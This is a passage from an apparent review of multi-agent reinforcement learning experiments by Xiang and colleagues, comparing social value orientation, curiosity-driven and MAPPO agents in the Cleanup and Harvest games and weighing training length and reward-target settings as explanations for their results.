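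Xiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the roles that agents took. Across all groups, the amount of waste cleaned correlated strongly with the group's return (0.88). The best SVO group and the curious group both had three agents that mostly cleaned and two that mostly ate, but the SVO agents kept more strictly to their roles and were better at them. The curious agents had therefore found the right division of labour without access to other agents' rewards.

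Training time may partly explain this. Each group trained for at most a million steps, a thousandth of the Melting Pot agents' training. Xiang and colleagues used each group's best point in training, which came after 222,000 and 258,000 steps for the SVO groups and 726,000 for the influential agents. An SVO agent's reward changes as soon as its co-players eat more apples, while a curious agent has to discover the benefits of cleaning by chance. The curious agent might therefore need more training to become equally good at its role.

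As in McKee and colleagues' experiments, the group with varied targets may have done better because its average target was higher, rather than because its targets varied. The best settings found in a search had an average target of 75° for the varied group and 30° for the uniform one. Xiang and colleagues also found that similar settings could lead to very different returns, depending on whether a group happened to learn to work together.

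In Harvest, the SVO agents and the self-supervised agents performed similarly, and the MAPPO agents did worst. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the game, because every agent has an interest in letting apples regrow and food is available without preparatory work. However, Guo and colleagues found a large gap between selfish learning and a common reward in their open version of Harvest. The small gap in Xiang and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from the short training or the layout of their map, so it is weak evidence that agents can do without others' rewards in games of this kind. As with reward exchange, the best setting depended on the game. The best average target for varied SVO groups was 15° in Harvest and 75° in Cleanup.
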